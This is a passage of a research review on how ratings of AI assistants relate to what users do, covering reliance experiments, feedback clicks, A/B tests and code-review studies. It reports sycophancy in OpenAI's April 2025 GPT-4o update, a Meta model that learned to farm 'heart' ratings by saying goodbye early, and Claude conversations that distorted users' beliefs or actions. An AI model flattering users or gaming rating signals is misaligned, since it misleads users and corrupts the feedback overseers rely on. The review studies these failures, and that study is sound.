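Consumers may be less attached to one assistant than companies are. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people in late 2025, mostly through online technology communities. Of 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used at least two assistants in the previous six months. People can try a second assistant without paying if it has a free version, so this doesn't mean that they readily cancel a subscription or change the assistant they open first.

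In the same survey, satisfaction predicted popularity poorly. Ratings for ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable, yet 66.7% of respondents had used ChatGPT and only about 25% had used each of the other two. People rated only the assistants they used, and those who strongly disliked one had probably stopped using it. That keeps average satisfaction high for every product, whatever its market share. The respondents were also keen users who volunteered, and fewer than 60 of them used Claude or DeepSeek, so the survey could have missed real differences.

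Ratings can also result from earlier choices. People whose first AI assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had come to it from a competitor. They may have grown used to its style and judged other assistants by it, or people who started elsewhere may have had different needs from the start. Either way, a long-standing user's high rating partly reflects what she chose years ago and is a poor guide to what a new user would pick.

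None of these studies follows the same people from their blind votes to the assistants they later use or pay for, and if such a study exists, it is not well known. Outside researchers can't do one with the public data, because Arena's log identifies voters only by a code derived from a network address, which doesn't connect them to any later subscription. OpenRouter's records show what a developer bought, but not how the people using the developer's application would have rated its answers.

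## Do ratings and reported trust predict whether people follow AI advice?

People who have chosen an AI assistant still decide whether to follow its advice each time it answers. A tenant may pay for a chatbot every month but ignore the letter it drafts to get her deposit back, because a friend told her to phone the landlord instead.

Researchers often ask people how good some advice was, or how much they trust the advisor, and use the answers to predict what they will do. Several experiments have recorded both the answers and the behaviour.

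### How researchers measure reliance

In most of these experiments, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and can then change her own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice, 20 of which used this design. Researchers need the first answer to distinguish people who followed the AI from people who already agreed with it.

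Suppose someone answers 20 yes-or-no questions. The AI agrees with her on 12 of them, and she keeps those answers. On the other eight it disagrees:

| | Questions | She switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | 5 | 3 |
| The AI is wrong | 3 | 1 |

Her switch rate is the share of disagreements in which she adopts the AI's answer, which is 4 out of 8, or 50%. Some studies divide by all the questions instead and would report 20% for the same behaviour. Her final answers match the AI's on 16 of the 20 questions, but that 80% is a poor measure of the AI's influence, since she had already given 12 of those answers before she saw any advice.

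When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves. The usual formula is

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone guesses that a repair will cost $200, the AI estimates $400 and she settles on $250, she has moved $50 of the $200 gap, so the weight is 50/200, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. If the advice equals her first guess, the formula divides by zero, so it cannot measure the influence of advice that confirms what people already think.

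Raees and Papangelis separate three ideas that people often confuse. Trust is an attitude, which researchers measure with statements such as "I can rely on this system". Reliance is an act, such as switching an answer. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The person in the example followed right advice in three cases out of five and resisted wrong advice in two out of three. If she had switched every time, her reliance would have been higher but less appropriate.

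People's trust in an AI system can easily differ from how much they rely on it. A traveller may doubt a translation app but use it because nobody nearby speaks her language, while an expert may trust a system and rarely need it. Asking people about their trust doesn't seem to change their behaviour much. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who had to report their trust in an AI assistant switched to its answers 48.6% of the time, compared with 49.9% for those who didn't.

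### Two earlier warnings

Campaign designers face a similar problem, because they often test health messages or advertisements by asking people which one seems more persuasive. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe pooled studies that had measured both how persuasive people judged messages to be and how much the messages changed attitudes or behaviour. The message that people judged more persuasive was the more effective one only slightly more often than expected by chance.

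His test was about ranking two messages correctly, and correct ranking is also the purpose of a leaderboard. But the test was hard, because if two messages work about equally well, chance largely determines which does better in a trial, and even perfect judges would often seem wrong.

In 2020, Zana Buçinca and colleagues ran two online experiments on how researchers evaluate explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their outputs. People's trust in a system and their preference for it did not predict how well they made decisions with its help. To decide well, people need to rely on a system appropriately, so one that persuades them to accept all its advice can earn high trust and still lead them to make more mistakes.

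### Trust in a fact-checking system

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) measured the link between trust and following advice in an experiment reported in *Show me the evidence*. They asked 208 people to imagine that their job was to publish verdicts on whether claims were true. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build.

For each of eight claims, participants saw an AI system's verdict and how certain it was, and could open the two documents it had used. They then chose to use that verdict or do more research. At the end, they rated their agreement with ten statements about the system, such as "I would characterise the AI system as honest", which gave each person a trust score between 10 and 50.

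People with higher trust scores used the AI's prediction more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Trust scores therefore accounted for about 18% (0.425 squared) of the variation between people in how often they followed the AI.

The correlation is still large enough to be of some use. If both measures follow bell curves, the person in a random pair of participants who trusts the system more will also follow it more about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the fitted line, ten extra points of trust went with following the AI about nine percentage points more often, which is less than one extra claim out of eight. This assumes the paper's slope is in percentage points.

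Some of the unexplained 82% must be noise, because eight decisions give only a rough estimate of a person's habits. A test with more decisions might show a stronger link.

A trust score also can't explain why the same person follows the AI on one claim but not the next. Participants used the AI's prediction 73% of the time when it was correct and 36% of the time when it was wrong. They could read the evidence themselves, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Whether the AI was right would predict a particular decision better than the participant's general trust in it.

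There are three reasons to be careful with the 0.425. Participants reported their trust after making their decisions, so some may have matched their answers to what they had just done. The decisions were also part of an imagined job with a flat payment. Finally, participants could choose "do more research" without having to do any.

The third reason is that the published correlations conflict. Warren and colleagues also report the correlation within each of three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation, and all three are negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The overall correlation of 0.425 could be positive only if the groups differed widely in both trust and following, but they barely differed in either. A reversed sign would explain the direction but not the size, since three correlations with an average size of 0.29 can't combine into 0.425 when the groups are so alike. If 0.29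 is nearer the truth, trust explains about 8% of the variation.

### Following an assistant that is always wrong

Everyone in the fact-checking study used the same system, so it couldn't show whether people rate good advisors higher than bad ones. To test this, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of the advice in the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

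Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. One question asked whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth the same size would be smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each and could change their answers.

The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. The helpful version always argued for the correct answer, the unhelpful version always argued for the wrong one, and a mixed version, used in some experiments, was right half the time. On the fifth question, the assistant always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant gave in. In some conditions, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, which Jones and colleagues call feedback.

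| Experiment | Final question | Feedback | Followed the helpful assistant | Followed the unhelpful assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | One she had confidently right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | One she had confidently right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not detectably reduce how much people followed the assistant's advice. In Experiment 3, people followed the unhelpful version slightly more than the helpful one, though the difference could be due to chance. With feedback, people followed the unhelpful assistant much less than the helpful one.

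The paper's abstract gives 21% as the rate of following the unhelpful assistant, while the rate in Experiment 1 was 61%. Both figures are correct, because the experiments used different kinds of final question. In Experiment 1, it was one of the questions participants had been least sure about, with an average confidence of 21%. In Experiment 3, it was the question they had most confidently answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%.

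Someone who is guessing might change her answer even without advice. Jones and colleagues estimate how often this would happen by assuming that a person with no confidence would switch half the time and a person who was certain would never switch. By that rule, about 40% of participants in Experiment 1 and about 3% in Experiment 3 would have switched by chance. With the unhelpful assistant, 61% switched in Experiment 1 and 21% in Experiment 3. These rates are roughly 21 and 18 percentage points above chance, and the Experiment 3 result was not statistically significant. Most of the difference between the two rates comes from how unsure people were to begin with.

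### Did their ratings match what they did?

After the last conversation, participants rated the assistant on several seven-point scales. On one, they rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, which the paper treats as a rating of reliability. In Experiment 1, the helpful assistant averaged 4.1 on this scale, the mixed one 3.9 and the unhelpful one 2.5. The order of the ratings matched how often participants had followed each assistant's advice on the final questions, which was 95%, 80% and 61% of the time, respectively.

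The ratings were a worse guide to how many people followed the advice. Of the people who rated the assistant, 61% had just done what it told them, though its score of 2.5 out of 7 might lead a developer to expect them to ignore it. The 61% comes from only about 36 people, so the true figure could plausibly be from 45% to 75%, but even 45% would be high for an assistant with that score.

The rating and the behaviour don't strictly contradict each other. Participants gave the rating after learning whether the final piece of advice was right, so they knew more than when they followed it. The rating also concerned real situations in general, while on the final question they had little idea of the answer and no money at stake. Someone could reasonably follow the assistant's advice on a question about billiard balls but not on her pension.

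Feedback affected ratings less than it affected behaviour. In Experiment 2, where nobody learned the correct answers, people followed the helpful and unhelpful assistants equally often, even though they rated the unhelpful one as being wrong more often (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Jones and colleagues conclude that ratings mostly agreed with behaviour across the four experiments, and that where the two differed, ratings were usually more sensitive to the quality of the advice.

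If people follow good and bad assistants equally but rate the good one higher, their ratings are a better guide to quality than their behavior is, which is the reverse of the usual worry about ratings. The ratings are still a poor guide to what people will do.

People who noticed errors did not become more cautious, because their resistance to false arguments depended on how much they already knew. Across the four experiments, when participants were 90% confident in their own answers, an assistant arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over one arguing for a falsehood. When they were 50% confident, the advantage was about one point. Most people consult an assistant when they are unsure, but rejecting a false argument on a question they felt sure about didn't lead participants to distrust the assistant on the next question, where they felt less sure.

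In Experiment 4, which compared AI advisors with human ones, participants' ratings matched their behaviour. They ended up with the AI's answer in 83% of conversations and the human's in 65%, including conversations in which the advisor agreed with them from the start. They also rated the AI as more persuasive, likeable and reliable. Trust in the AI started high. When the advisor disagreed with them in the first conversation, before it had any track record, 83% switched to the AI's answer and 50% to the human's.

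The assistants in these experiments were told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as they could. People may catch an ordinary chatbot's mistakes more easily if it argues less forcefully or backs down. Most participants were psychology students, and nobody earned more for being right. People with something to lose may examine advice more closely. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted moral advice from AI less often when the AI justified it badly, so the quality of the argument can matter.

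### Better ratings, same donations

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) used real money in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision, so an economist would count these choices as revealed preferences.

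Before deciding, one group discussed the choice with ChatGPT, a second discussed it with another participant, and a third received no advice. About a quarter of the study's 572 participants served as the human advisors.

People rated the AI advisors as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, and rated their advice as better. The differences were between 0.89 and 0.98 standard deviations, which are large effects in psychology. With a difference of 0.9, a randomly chosen person with an AI advisor would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person with a human advisor about 74% of the time.

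| | AI advisor | Human advisor | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Advisors who suggested a sum | 64% | 33% | – |
| Average sum suggested | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |
| Advisors who endorsed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | – |

The differences between the donations were small enough to be due to chance. But the experiment was poorly suited to test whether ratings of advice predict its influence, because the AI and human advisors who named a sum suggested almost the same one. People would donate similar amounts even if they followed one advisor much more closely than the other.

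Suppose everyone plans to give £25 and every advisor who names a sum suggests £36. People who hear a sum from an AI advisor move 60% of the way to it, and people who hear one from a human advisor move 20%. When people whose advisor named no sum are included, the average donations are about £29.20 with an AI and £25.70 with a human. The weight of advice is three times as high for the AI, and average donations differ by £3.50. The actual experiment had a margin of error of about £5.50 for a difference between two groups, so it could easily have missed a difference of this size. Maier and colleagues also ran a more precise comparison, which adjusted for what people had planned to give before the conversation, and again found no difference.

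Most AI advisors also endorsed the plan that the person already had. Someone who gets such advice donates the same amount whether she follows it or ignores it. People who felt that their advisor agreed with them also found it less manipulative, so the endorsement may have raised the ratings without changing donations. The AI advisors also wrote 525 words per conversation, against 65 for the human advisors, and longer answers earned higher ratings in PRISM.

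A stronger test would have the advisors suggest different sums. When the researchers asked the AI to make the decision itself, without a conversation, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, so it could have suggested that sum. If half the advisors of each kind had argued for £20 and half for £80, the experiment could have shown whether people move further towards advisors they rate highly. The experiment as run shows that one kind of advisor can be rated much higher than another without any change in what people do.

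### Asking for advice and handing over the decision

People may also like an advisor in one role but not want it in another. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and built three AI advisors for each person. The first recommended the decisions the person's values favoured, but for reasons they cared less about. The second gave reasons they cared about but recommended the opposite decision. The third matched them on both decisions and reasons.

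The participants read all three advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. About 40% of the time, they chose to ask the advisor that shared their reasons but opposed their decision, more often than they chose either of the others. They may have wanted to hear the other side from someone who understood them.

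That preference weakened when the researchers described new tasks in which an advisor would give advice, draft a message or act on the person's behalf. Choices moved towards the advisor that matched on both counts, and more people wanted no advisor, with 12% choosing none for consultation and 38% when the advisor would act for them. These choices were hypothetical, so they are stated preferences. Still, if people's favourite advisor changes with the role, a single rating of an advisor can't predict how they will use it in every role.

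### What people say they did

Few experiments track whether people act on advice about their own lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) came closer than most. In the study, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

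In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Some may have tried a running route or novel it suggested, but others may have said yes too readily when a researcher asked, or done what they were going to do anyway. The gap of 16 percentage points is therefore more informative than the 75.6%. It still doesn't measure how much the AI changed people's behaviour, because the two groups received different kinds of advice, and advice to see a doctor is harder to follow than advice to read a novel.

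Of the people with the most serious problems, 62% said they had acted on the model's advice, and the rate was about the same for minor and consequential steps. Giving the model personal details about the participant raised the rate of following advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Following the advice did not improve people's long-term well-being more than talking about hobbies did.

Length may affect ratings more than it affects whether people follow advice. Longer responses raised ratings in PRISM, but in the study by Luettgau and colleagues, the chatbot's messages were not longer, on average, when people later followed the advice than when they didn't. This comparison is only suggestive, because Luettgau and colleagues did not vary length independently and the two studies involved different people and tasks. People did follow advice more often after conversations that contained more concrete suggestions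 relative to their length, as one would expect if people act on steps they can take and not on the number of words.

All this depends on people's own reports, and people can be badly wrong about how they use AI. For *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) recruited 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude. Each participant ranked the ways they used AI for personal questions, then uploaded their chat history. An AI model sorted their 140,834 messages into eight kinds of request. In four kinds, users ask the AI to make a judgement, such as "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" In the other four, they ask for help reaching their own judgement, such as which factors might make the criticism fair.

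Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named the kind of request they made most often. Picking at random among the eight kinds would have produced about six or seven correct answers. The errors mostly made the participants look better. Asking the AI to make a decision was the most common kind of request across the group, but it ranked fourth in participants' own reports. Asking for several perspectives on a judgement ranked second in their reports but was second to last in practice.

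Some of the mismatch may come from how the messages were sorted. The AI model and human experts agreed well but not perfectly on how to classify requests, and participants may have understood the category descriptions differently. However, 51 of the 52 participants accepted their results as accurate once they saw them, and two-thirds said they were surprised. One had not realized that 66% of her personal requests asked the AI what to think or do.

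Cheng and colleagues measured how people ask, which is only part of reliance. Someone can ask a chatbot whether to leave her job, get a confident yes, and still stay. But people who misremember what they typed are unlikely to remember accurately how much a reply influenced them, and researchers can at least check what people typed against a record.

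## What do feedback clicks and usage logs from live products show?

Companies that run AI assistants have the kind of record that Cheng and colleagues had to ask volunteers for. They can see what a user typed and whether the user clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, copied the answer or came back the following week. Some of these signals are ratings and some are behaviour, and both can mislead.

### Which signals are ratings?

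Thumbs and hearts are ratings. The other common signals are things users do for their own purposes, and the company has to guess why they did them.

| Signal | Kind | Good sign if | Bad sign or no sign if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb or heart | Rating | She found the answer useful | She liked only its tone |
| Asking for a new answer | Behaviour | She wants a second version to choose from | The first one was useless |
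| Copying the text | Behaviour | She uses it | She rewrites it or has someone check it |
| Accepting a code suggestion | Behaviour | She keeps it | She deletes it a minute later |
| Sending another message | Behaviour | She is interested | The answer left something out |
| Returning next week | Behaviour | The assistant helped | Her employer pays for it, or it is a habit |

Companies often use simple rules to interpret user behavior. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes tests of AI answers in a search product. An answer counts as useful if the user stays on it for more than five seconds, and as a likely failure if they scroll past within 1.5 seconds. But a user can also spend more than five seconds on an answer because it is confusing. *SkillChain* (2026), on a shopping assistant, counts the users who ask a follow-up question or click on a product. But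 a follow-up isn't always a good sign. In PRISM-X, people sent more messages to a model after it had failed to reply.

Logs also don't record what happens outside the product. A tenant who reads an AI's advice and phones her landlord leaves the same record as one who reads it and gives up.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried five user signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" reaction, a thumbs up, a thumbs down and written feedback. Only continuing the conversation and the thumbs up worked reliably enough to help select training examples. The signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, so the team relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences.

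### Few people click

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that users of Meta's general assistant put a heart on about one message in a thousand. The hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. Hearts are therefore of little use for judging answers to tax questions, for example.

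When so few people click, a change in who clicks can look like a change in quality. Suppose an assistant gives 900 good answers and 100 bad ones. Users click thumbs up on 1% of the good answers and thumbs down on 5% of the bad ones. That makes 9 thumbs up and 5 thumbs down, so 64% of the clicks are positive. A new version gives equally good answers in a friendlier tone, and users now click thumbs up on 2% of the good ones. That makes 18 thumbs up and 5 thumbs down, so 78% of the clicks are positive.

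Clicks are somewhat related to later behaviour. Han and colleagues checked which new users of the assistant were still active in their second week. When the share of first-day messages a user marked with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 1.08 times as high. The same increase in thumbs up went with odds 1.05 times as high, and in thumbs down, 0.93 times. If half of users normally stay, odds 1.08 times as high would mean 51.9% staying. That difference is small, especially since 10 percentage points is a large increase for the average user, who puts a heart on 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues adjusted for first-day use, but cheerful or curious people may still both click more and stay longer.

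### Thumbs on conversations that could mislead the user

The largest published analysis of thumbs concerns conversations in which pleasing the user and helping her may conflict. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They looked for three kinds of risk:

- The AI could distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming that her colleagues are conspiring against her.
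- It could replace her value judgements, for example by declaring her partner "toxic".
- It could take over her actions, for example by writing the break-up message for her to send.

The researchers sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. A small Claude model screened out conversations clearly unrelated to these risks, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, graded each risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers then calculated the share of ratings that were thumbs up.

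For each kind of risk, that share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe risk than across all conversations. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within every subject area, so coding conversations alone don't explain it. Risks are rare in coding, and a broken program may earn a thumbs down, which could have lowered the overall share.

The thumbs ratings still don't show that users prefer a riskier answer to a safer one, because each user saw only one conversation and we don't know how they would have rated a more cautious reply. People who ask an AI to settle a quarrel may also be easier to please than people who ask it for a balanced view. The grading could also have created part of the link between risk and thumbs up. In summaries of the conversations with severe risk to actions, users accept the AI's drafts with replies such as "perfect". If the grading model treats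 such replies as a sign that users have stopped thinking for themselves, it will more often flag satisfied users, who are also more likely to click thumbs up.

### Do ratings fall when people act on the answer?

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the risk had become real. Some users wrote that they instantly regretted sending a message the AI had drafted. The share of thumbs up was well below the baseline where the grading model found signs of distorted actions or value judgements. But it was above the baseline where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, even though some of them had acted on it by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages.

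The difference in ratings between beliefs and actions may come from how the grading model identified distorted actions, since regret was one of the signs it used. Someone who writes "you made me do stupid things" will probably click thumbs down, so low ratings are close to guaranteed in that group. Users who sent the AI's message and were happy with the result would mostly not be in it. People might also rate an answer more accurately once they have acted on it, because someone who still holds a false belief doesn't know that anything went wrong. To test this, researchers would have to follow everyone who acted, however it turned out.

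The result for value judgements is even weaker. The researchers could not find a clear case of a distorted value judgement to test their grading model's instructions on, though they had a handful of cases for beliefs and actions.

They tested the main risk grades more thoroughly, on 50 conversations that one person had labelled for seven characteristics each. The model's grade matched the person's exactly in 74% of the 350 judgements and was within one level in 96%. A one-level difference can matter because the analysis of thumbs ratings depends on the line between mild and moderate. The screening model also discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full grading would have marked as moderate or severe.

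Random grading errors would mix ordinary conversations into the risky group and pull its ratings towards the baseline, so they would be more likely to hide a difference than to create one. Errors that depend on how pleased the user sounds could create a difference that isn't real.

These conversations are also unusual. In a separate random sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, chosen without regard to thumbs ratings, about one in 1,300 showed severe risk to beliefs. Signs that the user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% (roughly 720 conversations), and signs of a distorted action in 0.018% (roughly 270). The true numbers are probably higher, since users who regret a message have little reason to tell the chatbot. Anthropic adds that people tend to click when a conversation was notably good or bad, so the thumbs probably over-represent both extremes.

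An assistant trained on human preferences won't necessarily learn the behaviour that users give a thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, then used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best reply to each. The chosen replies were about as likely as the average reply to take over the user's judgement. Anthropic had trained that reward model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones.

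### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that had done well on ratings and in a live test, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew at each stage.

For this update, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to its training scores, which also covered qualities such as correctness and safety. OpenAI also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

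OpenAI then checked the combined model in three main ways:

1. Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees it, generally looked good.
2. An A/B test, in which a company gives different users different versions and compares the results, suggested that the small group who tried the new model liked it. OpenAI's A/B tests record thumbs, choices between two answers, and usage.
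3. Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some said that it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none of the formal checks measured sycophancy.

OpenAI relied on the numbers despite the testers' concerns and released the update to everyone on 24 and 25 April. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

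The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its later account, OpenAI says it believes that the changes together weakened the main training score, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and has not published a comparison with a model trained without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

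As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, ratings did not conflict with behaviour here. The A/B test measured usage as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI describes the results as positive. But a brief test gives users little time to find out that an assistant's praise was worthless or its encouragement was bad advice. User feedback had favoured the release, but it also helped OpenAI notice the problem once everyone had the model.

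OpenAI has since said it will block a release over problems such as sycophancy, deception or unreliability, even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to test specifically for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and let volunteers try some updates early.

### Do offline scores predict live tests?

Three studies from Meta compare scores calculated before a release with what users did afterwards. Nie and colleagues report the most favourable evidence for human ratings. Their annotators read conversations with AI characters and picked the more engaging of two replies, and the team trained new models mainly on those choices. In seven-day A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth of engagement and 19.4% in depth.

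If each version had been equally likely to raise or lower engagement, seven or more successes out of eight would happen only 3.5% of the time. So the annotators' preferences seem to have predicted the direction of the change. But the team tested only versions that had done well offline. If the rejected versions would also have raised engagement, the offline scores were less useful than they appear. The training also used some data on user behaviour. The annotators judged almost exactly what the live test measured, which makes this an easier test than predicting whether advice will work from which answer people prefer.

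Han and colleagues compared annotators with users more directly. They trained three versions of an assistant, varying how much they rewarded answers likely to receive a heart. They measured helpfulness with a second score, trained on expert annotators' choices.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
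| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Of these three versions, the one that did best by the annotators' standard received the fewest hearts from users. But both measures are ratings, and Han and colleagues produced the disagreement deliberately by training increasingly hard for one of them. In their work overall, answers that scored well on helpfulness also tended to score well on hearts.

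The rise in "bye" shows how a rating can fail to measure what it is supposed to. Users often leave a heart as they say goodbye, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model learned to say goodbye too early. In some conversations, the version with the highest weight on hearts said it in every reply. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues suspect that this raises short-term ratings but reduces long-term use, though they do not report whether users of those versions came back less.

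Han and colleagues also tested the score that predicts hearts on ten other models, none of which they had trained to attract hearts. The correlation between the score and the change in hearts in live tests was 0.95. With only ten models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is high. Past hearts therefore predict future hearts well, though Han and colleagues warn that long-term outcomes, such as whether users stay, are much harder to predict.

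### A score trained on behaviour can fail too

A score based on behaviour might predict behaviour better than ratings do. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a model on logs from a Meta assistant to predict whether a user would return within six hours of a conversation. They applied it to answers from new versions of the assistant that no user had seen, and checked whether it predicted which version would win a seven-day test of engagement.

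The main results cover 113 comparisons between versions. Some compare models from different capability tiers, meaning stronger or weaker classes of model. The adjusted score also uses a few facts known before the test, including the tier.

| Models compared | Score | Predictions | Right | Opposite to the result | No clear result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tiers | Behaviour only | 32 | 1 | 31 | 0 |
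| Different tiers | Adjusted | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Same tier | Behaviour only | 40 | 23 | 0 | 17 |
| Same tier | Adjusted | 42 | 25 | 0 | 17 |

The behavioural score never ranked models of the same tier in the wrong order, but it was almost always wrong when comparing models from different tiers. One possible reason is that people return quickly when an answer did not finish the job, so a better model could cause fewer quick returns and still gain more use over a week. Li and colleagues do not test this. The comparisons come from only eight experiments and often share a model, so the 31 errors are not independent.

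The adjusted score predicts results between tiers well almost entirely because it uses information about which model belonged to the higher tier. It is useful for deciding what to test first, but its success isn't evidence that someone reading the answers could have predicted the result. On a set of 157 comparisons, 73% of the adjusted score's predictions were right, compared with at most about 45% for each of five other methods that Meta teams used, a mix of AI judges and automatic rules. Li and colleagues did not include human raters.

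### When a better assistant looks worse

Even a perfect rater could disagree with an A/B test, because users ask a good assistant for different things than they ask a poor one. Hannah Li's *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) illustrates this with an invented example in which a company counts a draft e-mail as a success if the user copies it.

A hundred people try an old model and another hundred try a new one. Everyone starts with a routine request, such as moving a meeting. If the draft is unusable, users leave. If it is usable but bland, they make another routine request. If it is excellent, they trust the model with something difficult, such as a message about their worries over the team's direction. On routine requests, the old model writes an excellent draft 10% of the time and the new one 80%.

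| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable drafts for routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Usable drafts for difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Second requests that are difficult | 10 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Usable drafts for all second requests | 83% | 72% |

The new model is at least as good as the old one at both kinds of task, and raters who compared the two on the same prompts would prefer it. But users in the A/B test copy a smaller share of its drafts, because its good work has encouraged them to ask for harder things. A company that trained its model to get more drafts copied could therefore raise its copy rate by steering people towards easy requests.

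An A/B test can also miss an improvement. If users learned from the old model not to ask for difficult messages, they may not discover within a week that the new one can write them.

### Accepting code and keeping it

Programmers' decisions about AI output leave a record, because code either stays in a project or is removed. A coding assistant can record whether a programmer accepted a suggestion, which takes one key press, and how much of it is still there a day later. The two measures can rank assistants differently. Suppose programmers accept 40 of every 100 suggestions from assistant A and keep 20 of them, while they accept 30 from assistant B and keep 27. A has the higher acceptance rate, but B contributes more lasting code and wastes less of the programmer's time.

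For larger changes, a project's maintainers decide what goes into its code. When they merge a patch (add a proposed change to the project), they have to deal with the consequences, so the merge is a revealed preference. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review patches and say whether they would merge them. None of the patches they accepted were added to the projects, so their answers are stated preferences.

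METR tested whether AI patches that pass a benchmark's automatic tests are good enough for real projects. It asked the projects' maintainers to review 296 patches by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, along with 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell the maintainers which were which. For the 47 human patches, we can compare the maintainers' hypothetical decisions with the projects' real ones.

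The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the patches that the projects had actually merged. With 47 patches, the true rate could plausibly be between 54% and 80%. Their error was the opposite of the one in price surveys, where people mostly say yes too often.

The conditions of the review may explain much of this. The reviewers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, the code was old, and the reviewer of a patch may not have been the person who merged it years ago. METR also paid a bonus for reviews that other maintainers judged to be high quality, which gave reviewers a reason to look for faults. Most of the disagreement was about finishing touches, since the reviewers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being ready.

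METR's use of only merged human patches also meant that the reviewers could disagree with the original decision only by rejecting a patch. Nobody knows how many human patches they would have accepted that the projects had turned down.

METR divides the acceptance rate for AI patches by 68%, which raises it from 34% to 50%, and concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests. If reviewers accept some bad patches, this correction overstates how many AI patches deserve merging. Suppose that 40% of a model's patches deserve merging, and that reviewers accept 68% of those and 10% of the rest. They will accept 33% in total, and dividing by 68% gives 49% instead of 40%.

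## When ratings, behaviour and benefit disagree, which should be believed?

People mostly use assistants because they expect some benefit, such as a better report or an end to a quarrel, and neither ratings nor choices measure that benefit directly. Someone can rate an assistant highly, return to it every day and still be worse off for using it. Behaviour therefore shouldn't automatically override ratings when the two conflict, even though a person who acts on an answer has more at stake than one who scores it.

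### Why choices might show what serves people

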